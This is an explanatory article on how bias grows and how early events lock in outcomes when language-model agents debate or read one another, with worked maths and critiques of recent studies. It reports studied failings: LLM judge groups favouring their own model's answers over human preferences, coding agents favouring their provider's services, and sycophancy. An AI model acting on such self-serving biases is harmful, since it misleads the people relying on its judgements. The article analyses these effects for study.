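# Bias amplification and path dependence among interacting language model agents

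## What do bias amplification and path dependence mean among interacting agents?

Bias amplification and path dependence can appear when several programs built on language models read and answer one another over many rounds. Bias amplification means that agents that each slightly favour an option come to favour it more strongly after an exchange. Path dependence means that the same agents, given the same task, can finish in different places because their first exchanges went differently. The two effects often occur together, but either can occur alone, and they require different measurements. Both matter in practice because researchers have tried groups of debating models on decisions in law, finance and medicine, and Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, describes a shift from prototypes towards real deployment.

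### What an agent is and how it remembers

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text. Given a piece of text (the prompt), it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It draws one of them, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The sampling temperature controls how random the draw is. At a low temperature the program nearly always draws the most likely word, and at a high temperature it draws less likely words more often. An agent is a language model that has a task, a role and a record of earlier exchanges, and whose output other agents can read. The role can be a single sentence in the prompt, such as "You are a cautious investor."

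A language model ordinarily stores nothing between one answer and the next. An agent in round five can refer to round one only because the surrounding software has copied round one, or a summary of it, into the new prompt. In *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of multi-turn interaction, Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) write the history at turn t as h = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, …, qₜ), where each q is an input and each r is a response. The model draws its next response from a probability distribution that depends on that whole history, plus any notes or retrieved documents that the software supplies. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so designers of long interactions cut the history, summarise it, or store it outside the model and fetch parts of it when needed.

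This is the mechanism behind both effects. A word that came up by chance in round one becomes a fixed input to every later round that still includes it. The choice of what to keep also matters, because a summary that keeps a verdict but drops the doubts attached to it gives later agents a more certain verdict than the first agent reached.

Li and colleagues also separate static tests, in which the researcher writes the conversation in advance, from interactive ones, in which the model's response changes what it reads next. Many experiments on conformity (an agent's tendency to move towards the answers it sees other agents give) are static. The researcher shows a model an invented majority and counts how often the model adopts the majority's answer. This measures susceptibility but cannot show a bias growing from round to round, because the model's answers don't affect the majority it sees.

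### Four set-ups

Most experiments use one of four arrangements, which differ mainly in topology, the pattern of who can read whose output.

In a group debate, each agent first answers alone. The software then shows each agent the others' answers and asks for a new one, and this cycle (a round) repeats. Okawa had ten agents running on GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, build stock portfolios this way over seven rounds, and measured the share that went to American companies. At a sampling temperature of 0.1, the lean in the first round spread across the group and grew stronger within a round or two. At 0.8 and 1.4, the groups were more resistant to this effect.

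In a chain, each agent sees only what its predecessor wrote. If the last agent's output goes back to the first, the chain becomes a loop. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025) gave two models one short seed sentence and let them respond to each other for a fixed number of steps, with no further outside input. Most conversations began coherently and later became repetitive, often around a single short phrase. The models, Mistral Nemo Base 2407 and Llama 2 13B, are small and old, so this may be weak evidence about newer ones.

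When agents are paired at random, the software picks two at a time, lets them interact and adds the result to their records. No agent sees the whole population, so an answer spreads only through many private interactions between pairs. In naming games, for example, two agents score when they independently pick the same word.

In a repeated game or market, agents make moves whose payoffs depend on what the others do, and the results of earlier rounds appear in the next prompt. Agents in a market may influence one another through prices or a running count of sales, even if they never exchange a sentence. A stable population average can hide a great deal of switching by individual agents. If half of all agents cooperate in every round, the same half may be cooperating each time, or every agent may be choosing at random. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore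 follows single agents through one repeated interaction and measures whether each keeps to its policy.

### Persistence, amplification and path dependence

A bias is a systematic tendency to favour an option more than the task warrants. It may be social (a preference for male candidates), factual (a common misconception) or arbitrary (a preference for the first item in a list). Individual bias is a single agent's bias before it interacts with others. Collective bias is the bias in a group's outcomes, measured over many runs.

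Suppose an agent, asked alone, chooses option A over an equally good option B 60 per cent of the time. A group of such agents then confers for ten rounds, and the experimenter repeats this a thousand times. If, on average, 60 per cent of the final answers are still A, the bias has persisted. If the average has risen to 90 per cent, the interaction has amplified the bias. Interaction can also reduce it. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that coordination can amplify an individual bias, overturn it, or create a bias where single agents had none. That paper reserves the term "collective bias" for the additional imbalance that interaction produces, which is close to what amplification means in the example above.

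Path dependence concerns how those thousand runs differ from one another, not their average. Suppose the agents have no preference, but by chance six out of ten say A in the first round, and the other four then join them. The run ends with ten votes for A. In the next run, B gets the early lead and ends with ten votes. Over a thousand runs, A and B each win about half the time, so there is no bias to amplify. In each run, conformity turns a small chance lead into a permanent consensus, which an observer of that run alone would call amplification. A group is in lock-in when it rarely leaves such a state after reaching it, even if another state would be better.

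Amplification and path dependence can therefore be present or absent independently of each other, and ordinary life supplies a case of each combination.

| Does a lean grow? | Do early events decide the end? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A microphone stands too close to its loudspeaker. A faint hum swells into a howl, and it is the same howl every evening. |
| No | Yes | Colleagues move into a new office, sit wherever there is room on the first morning and keep those desks for years. No desk is more popular than another. |
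| Yes | Yes | Two restaurants face each other. Strangers slightly prefer the sunny side but also go where others are eating. The sunny one fills up more often than taste alone would explain, yet on some evenings the first few parties cross the road and the rest follow. |
| No | No | Shoppers join the shorter of two queues. An early difference in length soon disappears. |

### The Pólya urn

The second row of the table has an exact mathematical model, the Pólya urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely.

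The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, there are then two red balls and one blue, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. The chance of two reds is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance of two blues is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After any number of draws, every possible count of reds is equally likely. After four draws, for instance, the sequence red, red, red, blue has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. If the blue draw comes first, the product is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20. The blue draw can fall in four places, so three reds and one blue have a total probability of 4/20, or 1/5, and each of the other possible counts of red has the same probability. As the draws go on, the share of red balls settles in every run, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 1, with no value favoured over any other.

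The expected share of red balls stays constant. If an urn has r red balls among N, the next draw adds a red ball with probability r/N, so the expected number of reds becomes r + r/N, which is r(N + 1)/N. Dividing by the new total of N + 1 balls gives an expected share of r/N, the same as before. The expected share therefore stays at one half in an urn that starts evenly split, and at two thirds in one that starts with two reds and one blue, so the second urn's initial bias persists. Individual runs spread over the whole range of shares while their mean stays fixed, so the urn shows path dependence without bias amplification.

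The early draws influence the outcome most. The first one moves the share of red from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3, a change of about 17 percentage points. When the urn holds 100 balls, half of them red, a red draw moves the share from 50/100 to 51/101, about half a percentage point. If an experimenter fixes the first draw as red and leaves the rest to chance, red ends up in the majority in three runs out of four.

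Changing the rule for adding balls produces other rows of the table. *Path Dependence* (Page, 2006), a political scientist's essay on what the term should mean, describes a Biased Pólya Process that begins with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Each draw adds balls of the drawn colour, but a brown draw adds far more than a maroon one. Brown's share therefore always grows from two thirds to nearly everything, whatever the early draws. In Page's Balancing Process, each draw adds a ball of the opposite colour, so the past affects every draw, but the urn always returns to half and half. Page concludes more broadly that increasing returns, meaning that a choice becomes more likely each time somebody makes it, are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to decide the long-run result. Showing that agents copy one another is therefore not enough to show path dependence.

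Page would not call the Pólya urn path-dependent, because only the number of red and blue draws matters in it, not their order. He reserves "path-dependent" for processes in which order can matter too, and coined "phat-dependent" for the looser kind. Most writers use "path-dependent" for both, as do the definitions above. The narrower sense still has some use for agents, since they can respond to the order of past choices in a debate that puts the full transcript in the prompt, but not in a market that shows them only a running total.

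Page also draws on a theorem that limits any claim of permanent lock-in. If a process has a finite number of states, fixed rules, and some route, however improbable, from every state to every other, its long-run behaviour does not depend on where it began. Agents that sample at a temperature above zero could in principle leave almost any consensus. Page notes, however, that the time needed may be so long that the prediction becomes meaningless. The theorem gives little reason to expect a group to leave a consensus within a seven-round debate, but because leaving remains possible in principle, lock-in should be defined as a state that a group *rarely* leaves.

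The idea of path dependence comes from economics. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, used the typewriter keyboard to argue that remote events, some of them accidents, can decide an economic outcome. At the start of the 1880s there were not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival layouts were multiplying. Then typists learned to touch-type on QWERTY, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on one standard. David compared this to a stronger version of the urn, in which one colour takes over completely but nobody can predict which. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, gave the general model, in which technologies improve as more people adopt them and random events can lock an economy into one that is not necessarily the most efficient. Economists still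 argue about whether QWERTY was the worse keyboard, but the mechanism does not depend on the answer.

### The control that amplification claims need

A group can look more biased than its members without any of them having influenced another. Take 11 agents that never communicate, each of which picks option A with probability 0.6, and let a majority vote decide. A wins if six or more agents choose it. Adding up the binomial probabilities for 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 and 11 votes gives about 0.75. With 101 agents the figure is about 0.98. An experimenter who compared "single agents choose A 60 per cent of the time" with "the group chooses A 75 per cent of the time" would have discovered arithmetic. (The same arithmetic makes majority votes more accurate than single voters when each voter is right more often than not.)

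So the proper comparison for an interacting group is a group of the same size, with the same models and prompts, whose agents answer independently and whose answers are pooled by the same rule. Only bias beyond that baseline counts as amplification. If the measure is the average share of agents choosing A rather than the winner of a vote, pooling leaves it at 60 per cent and the comparison is simpler. A stricter control also has the isolated agents answer again for the same number of rounds, seeing only their own earlier answers, because a model may change its answer when asked again whether or not it sees other agents' answers.

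Agents can agree without influencing each other. Ten copies of one model share their training and hence their leanings, and they will often agree for that reason alone. *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed agents on a square grid and used methods from statistical physics to estimate separately the influence of an agent's neighbours and that of the model's built-in preference. In the models examined, the built-in preference was much stronger and accounted for most of the alignment.

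That result does not carry over to every model and question. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) similarly separates bias from conformity by measuring how likely an agent is to choose an opinion at each level of support for it in the group. A mean-field model of conformity, in which each agent responds to the group's average opinion, then divides the combinations of model and question into two regions. In one, the agents' individual bias determines the group's only stable state. In the other, conformity is strong enough relative to bias that the group can remain in a state that runs against the agents' own preference once it gets there. Path dependence is possible only in the second region. The two papers give good reason to distrust general claims about whether language models herd, because the balance between bias and conformity has to be measured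 for each model and question.

### Two tests for path dependence

One way to look for path dependence is to start the same system many times from an identical state and compare the outcomes. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a single run cannot show whether a pattern is reproducible or just one of several that could have arisen. The study let agents decide freely whether, with whom and on which platform to communicate, and ran the same world repeatedly from the same initial conditions. It adds that repeated runs require an explicit model of chance, because outcomes will vary in any system that contains randomness.

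*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) includes that baseline. Its design follows the Music Lab, an experiment in which people downloaded unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets. Agents chose four of 48 newly generated songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each of 13 models, one world had 1,440 agents who worked independently. In 16 other worlds of 720 agents each, recommendation counts started at zero and every agent saw the counts so far. Eight of these worlds listed the songs in random order (weak influence), and the other eight listed the most recommended first (strong influence). The researchers measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's share of recommendations between pairs of the eight worlds in the same condition. For the baseline, they randomly split the independent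 world into halves of 720 agents and compared the halves, repeating this 1,000 times. The halves hardly differed, while the worlds with visible counts differed significantly more for all 13 models in both conditions.

Spread alone does not show that *early* events were responsible, since late accidents can also make worlds differ. Hashemi and colleagues therefore tested whether songs' shares among the first 30 agents predicted their shares among all later agents better than the songs' appeal in the independent world did. Early shares were the better predictor in 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and in all 13 under strong influence. In the human data from the Music Lab, early choices were the better predictor only when the list was sorted by popularity. The repeated-start test also cannot detect path dependence in a system with no randomness, which gives the same result every time,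 however sensitive it may be to its first round.

The other test covers that case. The experimenter changes only the first round, for example by scripting one agent's opening answer, and compares the final results of runs with and without the change. Any difference beyond chance variation is an effect of that change. Hashemi and colleagues cite experiments of this kind on people, in which one arbitrary positive rating set off herding and small arbitrary advantages led to further success. The same method works on a single model, with its first sentences serving as the first round. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) fixed different openings to a piece of reasoning, had the model write eight continuations of each and compared their average accuracy. The model had trouble recovering from a poor opening, even when the researchers inserted "wait" or "however" to prompt it to reconsider.

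A test for path dependence should compare how runs end, not how their second rounds differ, because early effects can fade. In Page's Balancing Process, forcing the first draw changes the odds of the next one but has no effect on the eventual mix. A similar but less complete correction happened with people in the Music Lab, where a later reanalysis, summarised by Hashemi and colleagues, found that songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal as choices accumulated. An experiment that stops after three rounds may therefore count an effect as path dependence even though it would have faded by the tenth.

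Records of ordinary use can suggest path dependence but rarely establish it. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, followed 7,955 human chatbot users through about 140,000 sessions and found that wordings from a user's earliest sessions recurred 5 to 50 times more often later. Early habits may have shaped later ones, but the same correlation would appear if each user had a settled way of writing from the start. Zhu and colleagues say that their data cannot settle questions of cause. Settling them would require assigning different first prompts to users at random.

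## Why does a small early lean persist and grow?

By a late round, an agent's prompt contains earlier text written by the agent itself and by other agents. Experiments on single agents show that early choices persist, though several of these results could have a more ordinary explanation. Okawa gives an explicit mathematical account of how a lean grows across a group. In this account, the outcome depends on how strongly agents conform, how many answers they see and how random their choices are.

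### An agent's own history

A simple measure of carry-over is how often a behaviour follows itself. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations with three small open models (Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.1 8B) and checked each answer for hallucination (any wrong answer to a factual question), refusal or sycophancy (going along with an answer that the user suggests), depending on the behaviour being studied. They ran 100 conversations of 20 alternating turns for each model on each of six question sets. The models always gave their most likely wording, so their word choice was not random.

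Simhi and colleagues treat a conversation as a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let p be the probability of the behaviour after a turn that showed it, and q the probability after a turn that didn't. They report the sum p + (1 − q), which is 1 when there is no carry-over between turns and exceeds 1 by the gap between p and q when there is. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, models refused 90 per cent of the time after a refusal and 33 per cent of the time after a compliant answer, which gives 1.57. The sum was only about 1.12 for factual questions and averaged 1.31 over all six sets. Two much larger models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, behaved in a broadly similar way.

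In a two-state chain, taken at face value, an early lean persists for a while but does not grow, because a turn's influence shrinks by the same factor at each step. A refusal raises the probability of refusing by 57 percentage points on the next turn, by about 6 points (0.57⁵) on the fifth turn after it, and eventually by almost nothing.

Even the persistence may be partly an artefact of question order. Simhi and colleagues put similar questions next to each other by starting from a random question and repeatedly adding the remaining one closest in meaning. A hard question about a medieval treaty would probably sit beside another like it, so even a model with no memory would make its errors in runs. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carry-over weakened. They conclude that carry-over needs a coherent topic, but it would also have weakened if the similarity of the questions had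 caused much of the original effect.

The models' average internal state when a behaviour was present pointed in a different direction from their average state when it was absent. The angle between the two was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal and 6 to 14 degrees for hallucination, and wider angles went with stronger carry-over (a rank correlation of 0.78). This correlation doesn't remove the doubt, because the carry-over figures come from the same sorted questions. A cleaner design would keep the question fixed and change only the answers that precede it.

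*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that design by holding the information constant and varying its order. Each task includes an ambiguous request and a statement that settles which meaning the user intends, and the clarification comes either after the request or before it. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50.0 per cent of tasks when the clarification came first and 42.8 per cent when the ambiguous request did. Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 55.4 and 45.7 per cent, respectively. Because only the order differs, this is evidence of path dependence even in Page's narrow sense.

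Lin and colleagues propose that the model settles on one meaning too early and then treats the clarification as a patch. They scored the final answers for contamination by the abandoned meaning. In conversations that began with an ambiguous request, code had about twice the contamination of ordinary writing (0.256 against 0.125) and a far lower success rate (24.4 against 69.3 per cent). That fits the explanation, because a wrong guess about a program's interface affects everything built on it, whereas a few edits can remove a wrong guess about a memo's audience. In coding tasks, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5 per cent of cases but changed their behaviour in only 86.4 per cent.

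In a small follow-up experiment, Lin and colleagues told the model, after the clarification, to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer. Success rose from 17.5 to 27.5 per cent, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. Summaries of the conversation helped less, and 62.5 per cent of them turned an open question into a settled one. The researchers tested two models from one company and used one of the two as the judge. Order matters in these tasks, but the reason is less certain, because they say they cannot rule out recency bias or other effects of a sentence's position in the prompt.

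Longer projects give an early choice more places to recur. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to write ten-file projects in which each file could use services from several competing companies. They recorded whether the first file used services from the company behind the model and, if it did, how often the same company appeared in four later files with unrelated purposes. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file in 149 of 197 runs, and in those runs Google accounted for 90.3 per cent of the choices in the later files. For GPT-5.4 Mini, whose ecosystem the study takes to be OpenAI and Microsoft, the first-file rate was 40.9 per cent and the later rate was 79.3 per cent.

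These percentages lack a comparison, because Catal and colleagues report what followed when a model chose its own company in the first file, but not when it chose another. If Gemini 2.5 Flash picks Google for nearly everything, it could reach 90 per cent in the later files without any influence from the first. The result for Qwen 3.6 Plus is more suggestive of influence, because the model used Alibaba in the first file in only 9 of 198 runs, yet Alibaba made up 77.8 per cent of its later choices in those nine. But nine runs is a very small sample, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 44 to 100 per cent. Staying with one supplier within a project is also often sensible engineering, so persistence here isn't necessarily a bias.

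The study does contain a sign of growth. Four of the ten files matched tasks that the same models had done one at a time. When the tasks were done separately, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google 18.8 percentage points more often than models with no tie to any of the companies. Within a project, the excess was 39.2 points. Something about the longer job roughly doubled the lean. It may have been the influence of earlier files, but the project setting also gave the model tools and several steps to work with, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

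### The newsvendor and the reversed order

The newsvendor problem, a standard exercise in inventory management, shows how easily a fixed habit can be mistaken for path dependence. A seller orders stock before knowing the demand and loses whatever remains unsold. In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this task to GPT-4, GPT-4o and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model over 15 rounds, and told the model the actual demand and its profit after each round. The selling price was always 12 francs. With demand spread evenly between 1 and 300, the best order is 225 at a unit cost of 3 francs (the high-margin condition) and 75 at a unit cost of 9 francs (the low-margin condition). Each run switched from one condition to the other, and the researchers repeated every set-up ten times.

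Liu and colleagues counted how often the agent moved its order towards the demand it had just seen. GPT-4, starting in the high-margin condition, did so 77.5 per cent of the time in the first four rounds and 80.0 per cent of the time after the switch to the low margin. Liu and colleagues interpret the similarity as a sign that the first condition established a way of deciding that persisted after the switch. But the two rates would also be similar if GPT-4 moved towards recent demand about four times in five under any conditions, without learning this from the first one.

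Only the reversed order can separate these explanations. If the starting condition matters, an agent should behave differently in the low-margin phase depending on whether that phase came first or second. For the adjustment rates, Liu and colleagues describe the reversed runs only in words and say that the later responses differed. Other results in the paper do come split by starting condition. One is a score for how far the average order moved from the middle of the demand range towards the best order, and it converts back into units:

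| Model | Average low-margin order, that phase first | Average low-margin order, after the high-margin phase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 172 | about 179 |
| GPT-4o | about 158 | about 179 |
| Llama 8B | about 160 | about 157 |

In the low-margin phase, GPT-4o ordered about 21 more units when the high-margin phase had come first, as carry-over would predict. GPT-4's orders differed by about 7 units, and Llama's by about 3 in the opposite direction. Phase order also affected GPT-4o more than GPT-4 in their responses to small forecasting errors. GPT-4o moved towards the latest demand 82.5 per cent of the time in runs that began with the low margin and 11.1 per cent in runs that began with the high margin, while GPT-4 did so 72.2 and 70.8 per cent of the time.

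The study provides some evidence of path dependence in GPT-4o but very little in GPT-4, the model behind the headline percentages. Even the GPT-4o result needs replication, because these figures come from ten repetitions and have no error margins. All three models are also old.

### Conformity as a cost

When several agents read one another, each answer can become a reason for the next agent to give it too. Okawa models this with equations that physicists developed for magnets, in which every atom behaves like a small needle that tends to line up with its neighbours. Each agent i chooses between two options, written σᵢ = +1 and σᵢ = −1. Either choice has a cost:

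Hᵢ(σ) = −λ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ σσⱼ − hσ

The sum runs over the other agents. Jᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i can see agent j's last answer and 0 if it can't. The product σσⱼ is +1 when the two answers agree and −1 when they differ, so agreement lowers the cost. The conformity λ sets how much each agreement counts. The last term is the agent's own preference, and a positive h lowers the cost of +1. Okawa divides h into a pull towards the correct answer and a bias. Several of her tests use questions with no correct answer, which leaves only the bias.

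Suppose an agent sees nine others, six of whom chose +1 and three of whom chose −1. The sum for option +1 is then 3. With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.05, the cost of +1 is −0.35 and the cost of −1 is +0.35.

The agent doesn't always take the cheaper option. Its choice follows a softmax rule, which turns costs into probabilities:

P(σ) = exp(−H(σ)/T) / [exp(−H(+1)/T) + exp(−H(−1)/T)]

The agent in the example chooses +1 with probability 0.67 at T = 1 and 0.97 at T = 0.2. A language model turns its scores for possible next words into probabilities with a rule of the same form, so Okawa identifies T with the sampling temperature.

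To get from one agent to the group, let m be the average of the group's choices, which is +1 if everyone chose +1, −1 if everyone chose −1, and 0 if they are evenly split. The mean-field approximation replaces the particular answers an agent sees with this average. If an agent sees z others, the sum in its cost becomes roughly zm, and the total push towards +1 is λzm + h.

An agent's expected choice is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1. Under the softmax rule this difference is tanh[(λzm + h)/T]. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that nearly equals its input for small values and levels off at +1 and −1. If every agent follows the same rule, the group's average in the next round is

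m(t+1) = tanh[β(Jm(t) + h)]

where β = 1/T and J = λz, the combined pull of all the answers an agent can see.

When h is zero and m is small, tanh(x) is close to x, so the equation reduces to m(t+1) ≈ βJm(t), and each round multiplies the group's lean by βJ. A chance lean shrinks if βJ is below 1, but if βJ is above 1 it grows until the S-curve flattens near consensus. The critical point, βJ = 1, is equivalent to λz = T, so a lean grows only when the conformity (λ) times the number of visible answers (z) exceeds the temperature (T). With λ = 0.1 and nine visible answers, that happens below a temperature of 0.9.

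This derivation assumes that each additional visible answer adds the same amount of pull, so the same agents become more prone to consensus in larger groups. This may not hold for agents that read text, because the tenth identical answer may add much less than the second. Some models of debate have no such drift; in them, the group's expected belief after a round equals its belief before it (a martingale).

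### Working through the recursion

The table shows the equation's results for J = 1 and h = 0.05, a slight preference for +1. The two starting points are an even split and a group with 80 per cent of its agents on −1 (m = −0.6), each run at a low and a high level of randomness.

| Round | β = 1.5, start at 0 | β = 1.5, start at −0.6 | β = 0.5, start at 0 | β = 0.5, start at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
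| 0 | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.07 | −0.68 | 0.02 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.19 | −0.74 | 0.04 | −0.11 |
| 3 | 0.34 | −0.77 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.81 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.88 | −0.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Limit | 0.89 | −0.82 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

At β = 1.5, an agent that sees nobody's answers chooses +1 about 54 per cent of the time. In a group that starts evenly split, interaction amplifies this lean until 94 per cent of agents choose +1. The same settings also produce path dependence, because a group that starts at −0.6 settles with about 91 per cent of its agents on −1, the option each would slightly disfavour if asked alone.

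The boundary between the two outcomes lies near m = −0.15. In the equation, a group of 100 agents drifts to +1 when 57 of them are on −1, and to −1 when 58 are.

At β = 0.5, both groups end in the same place, so the starting point has no lasting effect. Conformity still amplifies the lean. A lone agent would choose +1 about 51.2 per cent of the time and the group ends at 52.5 per cent, which doubles the lean from 0.025 to 0.05. Below the threshold, when the preference is weak, conformity multiplies the lean by about 1/(1 − βJ). Amplification therefore starts below the threshold, but a small lean can become a near-consensus, and history can matter, only above it.

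Crossing the threshold does not guarantee path dependence either. With β = 1.5 and J = 1, the state near −0.82 exists only while the preference h is below about 0.14. Above that value, the state disappears and every starting point leads to +1. The preference still grows, but early events don't affect the outcome. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* found the same division into two regions.

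### Why small groups blur the threshold

The equation describes the average behaviour of a very large group. In a real debate, m also moves by chance because each agent draws its answer at random. If ten agents each choose by a fair coin toss, the typical size of m is 1/√10, or about 0.32. For a thousand agents, it is about 0.03. Okawa represents this randomness by adding a noise term of order 1/√z to the equation. A large group changes abruptly from disorder to consensus as the temperature falls past the critical value, while a group of about ten changes gradually over a range of temperatures.

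The noise matters most at the start. Suppose β = 1.5 and h = 0.05, as before, and ten agents answer independently in the first round, each with a 54 per cent chance of choosing +1. In about 29 per cent of runs, six or more will choose −1. This puts m at −0.2 or lower, beyond the boundary at −0.15, so under the equation the group then moves towards −1. Later noise will bring some of these runs back, but a small group with a mild preference should still finish on the other option fairly often.

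Noise can also break up a consensus, more easily on one side than the other. If the ten agents have settled near +0.89 and all answer again, the chance that the group crosses the boundary in that round is about 1 in 170,000. From near −0.82, it is about 1 in 1,000. Either consensus would outlast a seven-round debate, but over thousands of rounds the group would spend nearly all its time on the option its members prefer. Whether such a system looks path-dependent or merely biased therefore depends partly on the number of rounds observed.

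### Okawa's experiments

Two of Okawa's four tests use realistic tasks. One is the stock-portfolio debate, in which ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each had $10,000 to spread over five assets. She averaged the results over 50 runs. The lean towards American companies grew at a temperature of 0.1, and the lean towards technology shares followed the same pattern. Returns were lower at that temperature than at higher ones, but this evidence is weak because it covers only the five weeks from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026.

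In the judging task, six agents compared pairs of answers to the same question, one written by GPT-3.5 and one by GPT-4, and debated for seven rounds which was better. The 148 pairs came from MT-Bench, which includes human preferences for them. The agents in each debate all ran on the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. At temperatures below about 0.5, groups quickly agreed that their own model's answers were better, and their agreement with the human preferences fell. The GPT-3.5 groups provide clearer evidence of bias, because a GPT-4 judge that prefers GPT-4's answer may be right.

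The agents answer the first round of both tasks alone, so it serves as a control. A rise in the average bias after that round can't come from pooling, but it could come from the instructions. From the second round on, the prompt told agents to revise and improve their answers "based on others' opinions", which is close to an order to conform. The value of λ in such an experiment therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

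Higher temperatures reduced the bias in these tasks but didn't remove it. In a later version where agents remembered only one round, groups at a temperature of 1.5 still had bias scores of about 0.92 in the investment task and 0.89 in the judging task, out of a maximum of 1. The investment score is the share of money in American companies. Some of that share is warranted, because any fund that tracks the world's stock markets also holds many American shares.

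The other two tests are simpler and closer to the mathematics. In one, agents chose between two neutral symbols, O and I. In the other, they read one of 33 short scenarios that Borah and Mihalcea had written to detect gender bias, and assigned a task such as coordinating security or arranging the food to either Jane or John. After the first round, each agent saw only the other agents' latest answers and an instruction to update its own. Its own earlier answers weren't in the prompt, so earlier rounds could affect it only through the other agents' answers.

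Okawa also set the individual bias directly, using an option that providers offer to add a number to a model's score for a particular word before the draw. She varied this number together with the temperature. For GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3, the results on both tasks had the shape that the equation predicts. Even a small added bias led to near-unanimity when the temperature was low, but unanimity required a large one when it was high. In the gender task, Llama groups at low temperature reached near-unanimity within a few rounds. Okawa also fitted the equation to groups of 11 agents that debated for six rounds at a temperature of 1.2, with ten runs per setting. In most cases its predictions fell within the spread of the runs.

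This last agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because she estimated λ and h from observed debates of the same kind. It shows that an S-curve describes how these groups move from one round to the next. Her experiments with mixed groups, sparser links and other settings test the theory more stringently.

Much of the evidence in the simpler tasks also uses the absolute value of m, which measures how united a group is but not which option it favors. If half the groups ended up unanimous for O and half for I, the absolute value would be 1 for every group, although the collective bias would be zero. Okawa treats any departure from an even split as a biased consensus, on the grounds that neither option is correct, but only the signed average of m over many runs can show whether a bias has grown.

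### Two difficulties in the paper

The reported group sizes for the realistic tasks are inconsistent. The first description and its appendix give ten agents for investment and six for judging. The later experiments, which compare uniform groups with groups of mixed temperatures, use six for investment and ten for judging, although the shorter memory is described as the only change in settings. This could be a writing error. If it isn't, the difference matters because the threshold in the theory depends on the number of visible answers. Going from ten agents to six reduces that number from nine to five and lowers the critical temperature by nearly half.

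Okawa's estimates of λ also raise a difficulty for the mechanism itself. λ was highest for DeepSeek V3, also positive for Llama and the base version of Qwen, and negative for the GPT models. She describes the negative values as weaker conformity, but in her equation they mean that agents move away from the majority. Such agents should dampen a shared lean, yet in her results GPT-4.1 Nano groups reach near-unanimity at low temperature.

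Low temperature alone might account for it. An agent that chooses an option 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 chooses it about 98 per cent of the time at 0.1, so ten copies of that agent will agree almost perfectly without reading each other's messages. In the equation, T divides both the preference h and the conformity term. Lowering T therefore strengthens both, and a plot of final agreement against temperature can't show which one caused the agreement.

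Using absolute values could also make a group that keeps switching sides look like a stable consensus. With J = −0.5, h = 0.05 and T = 0.1, and starting from independent answers, the recursion gives a group average of +0.46, then −0.95, +1.00 and −1.00, and it keeps alternating. Every agent abandons the majority at once, which creates a new majority on the other side. After the first round, the absolute value of m stays near 1. Okawa doesn't report that GPT groups behave this way, and the estimate of λ may simply be poor, because when nearly all rounds are close to unanimous, there is too little variation to distinguish conformity from preference.

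For Llama and DeepSeek, the experiments and the fitted values both support the explanation that conformity amplifies a small bias. For the GPT models, the investment task shows a rise after the first round, but the results on the two simpler tasks don't establish that conformity was the cause. Establishing this would require the control with isolated agents, which takes little compute.

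## Do repeated rounds of debate correct errors or entrench them?

On questions that have a right answer, conformity corrects the remaining agents when most start out right, but leads agents to abandon right answers when most start out wrong. The first experiments on debate reported large gains in accuracy. Later experiments compared debate with a simple vote among the same agents and found that the vote alone accounted for most of the gain.

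### The original protocol

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the form of group debate that the later studies build on. The agents are usually copies of one model. After the first answers, each agent receives the others' full answers, with a prompt to use them as additional information and give an updated answer. Most of the experiments ran two rounds of debate among three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2023.

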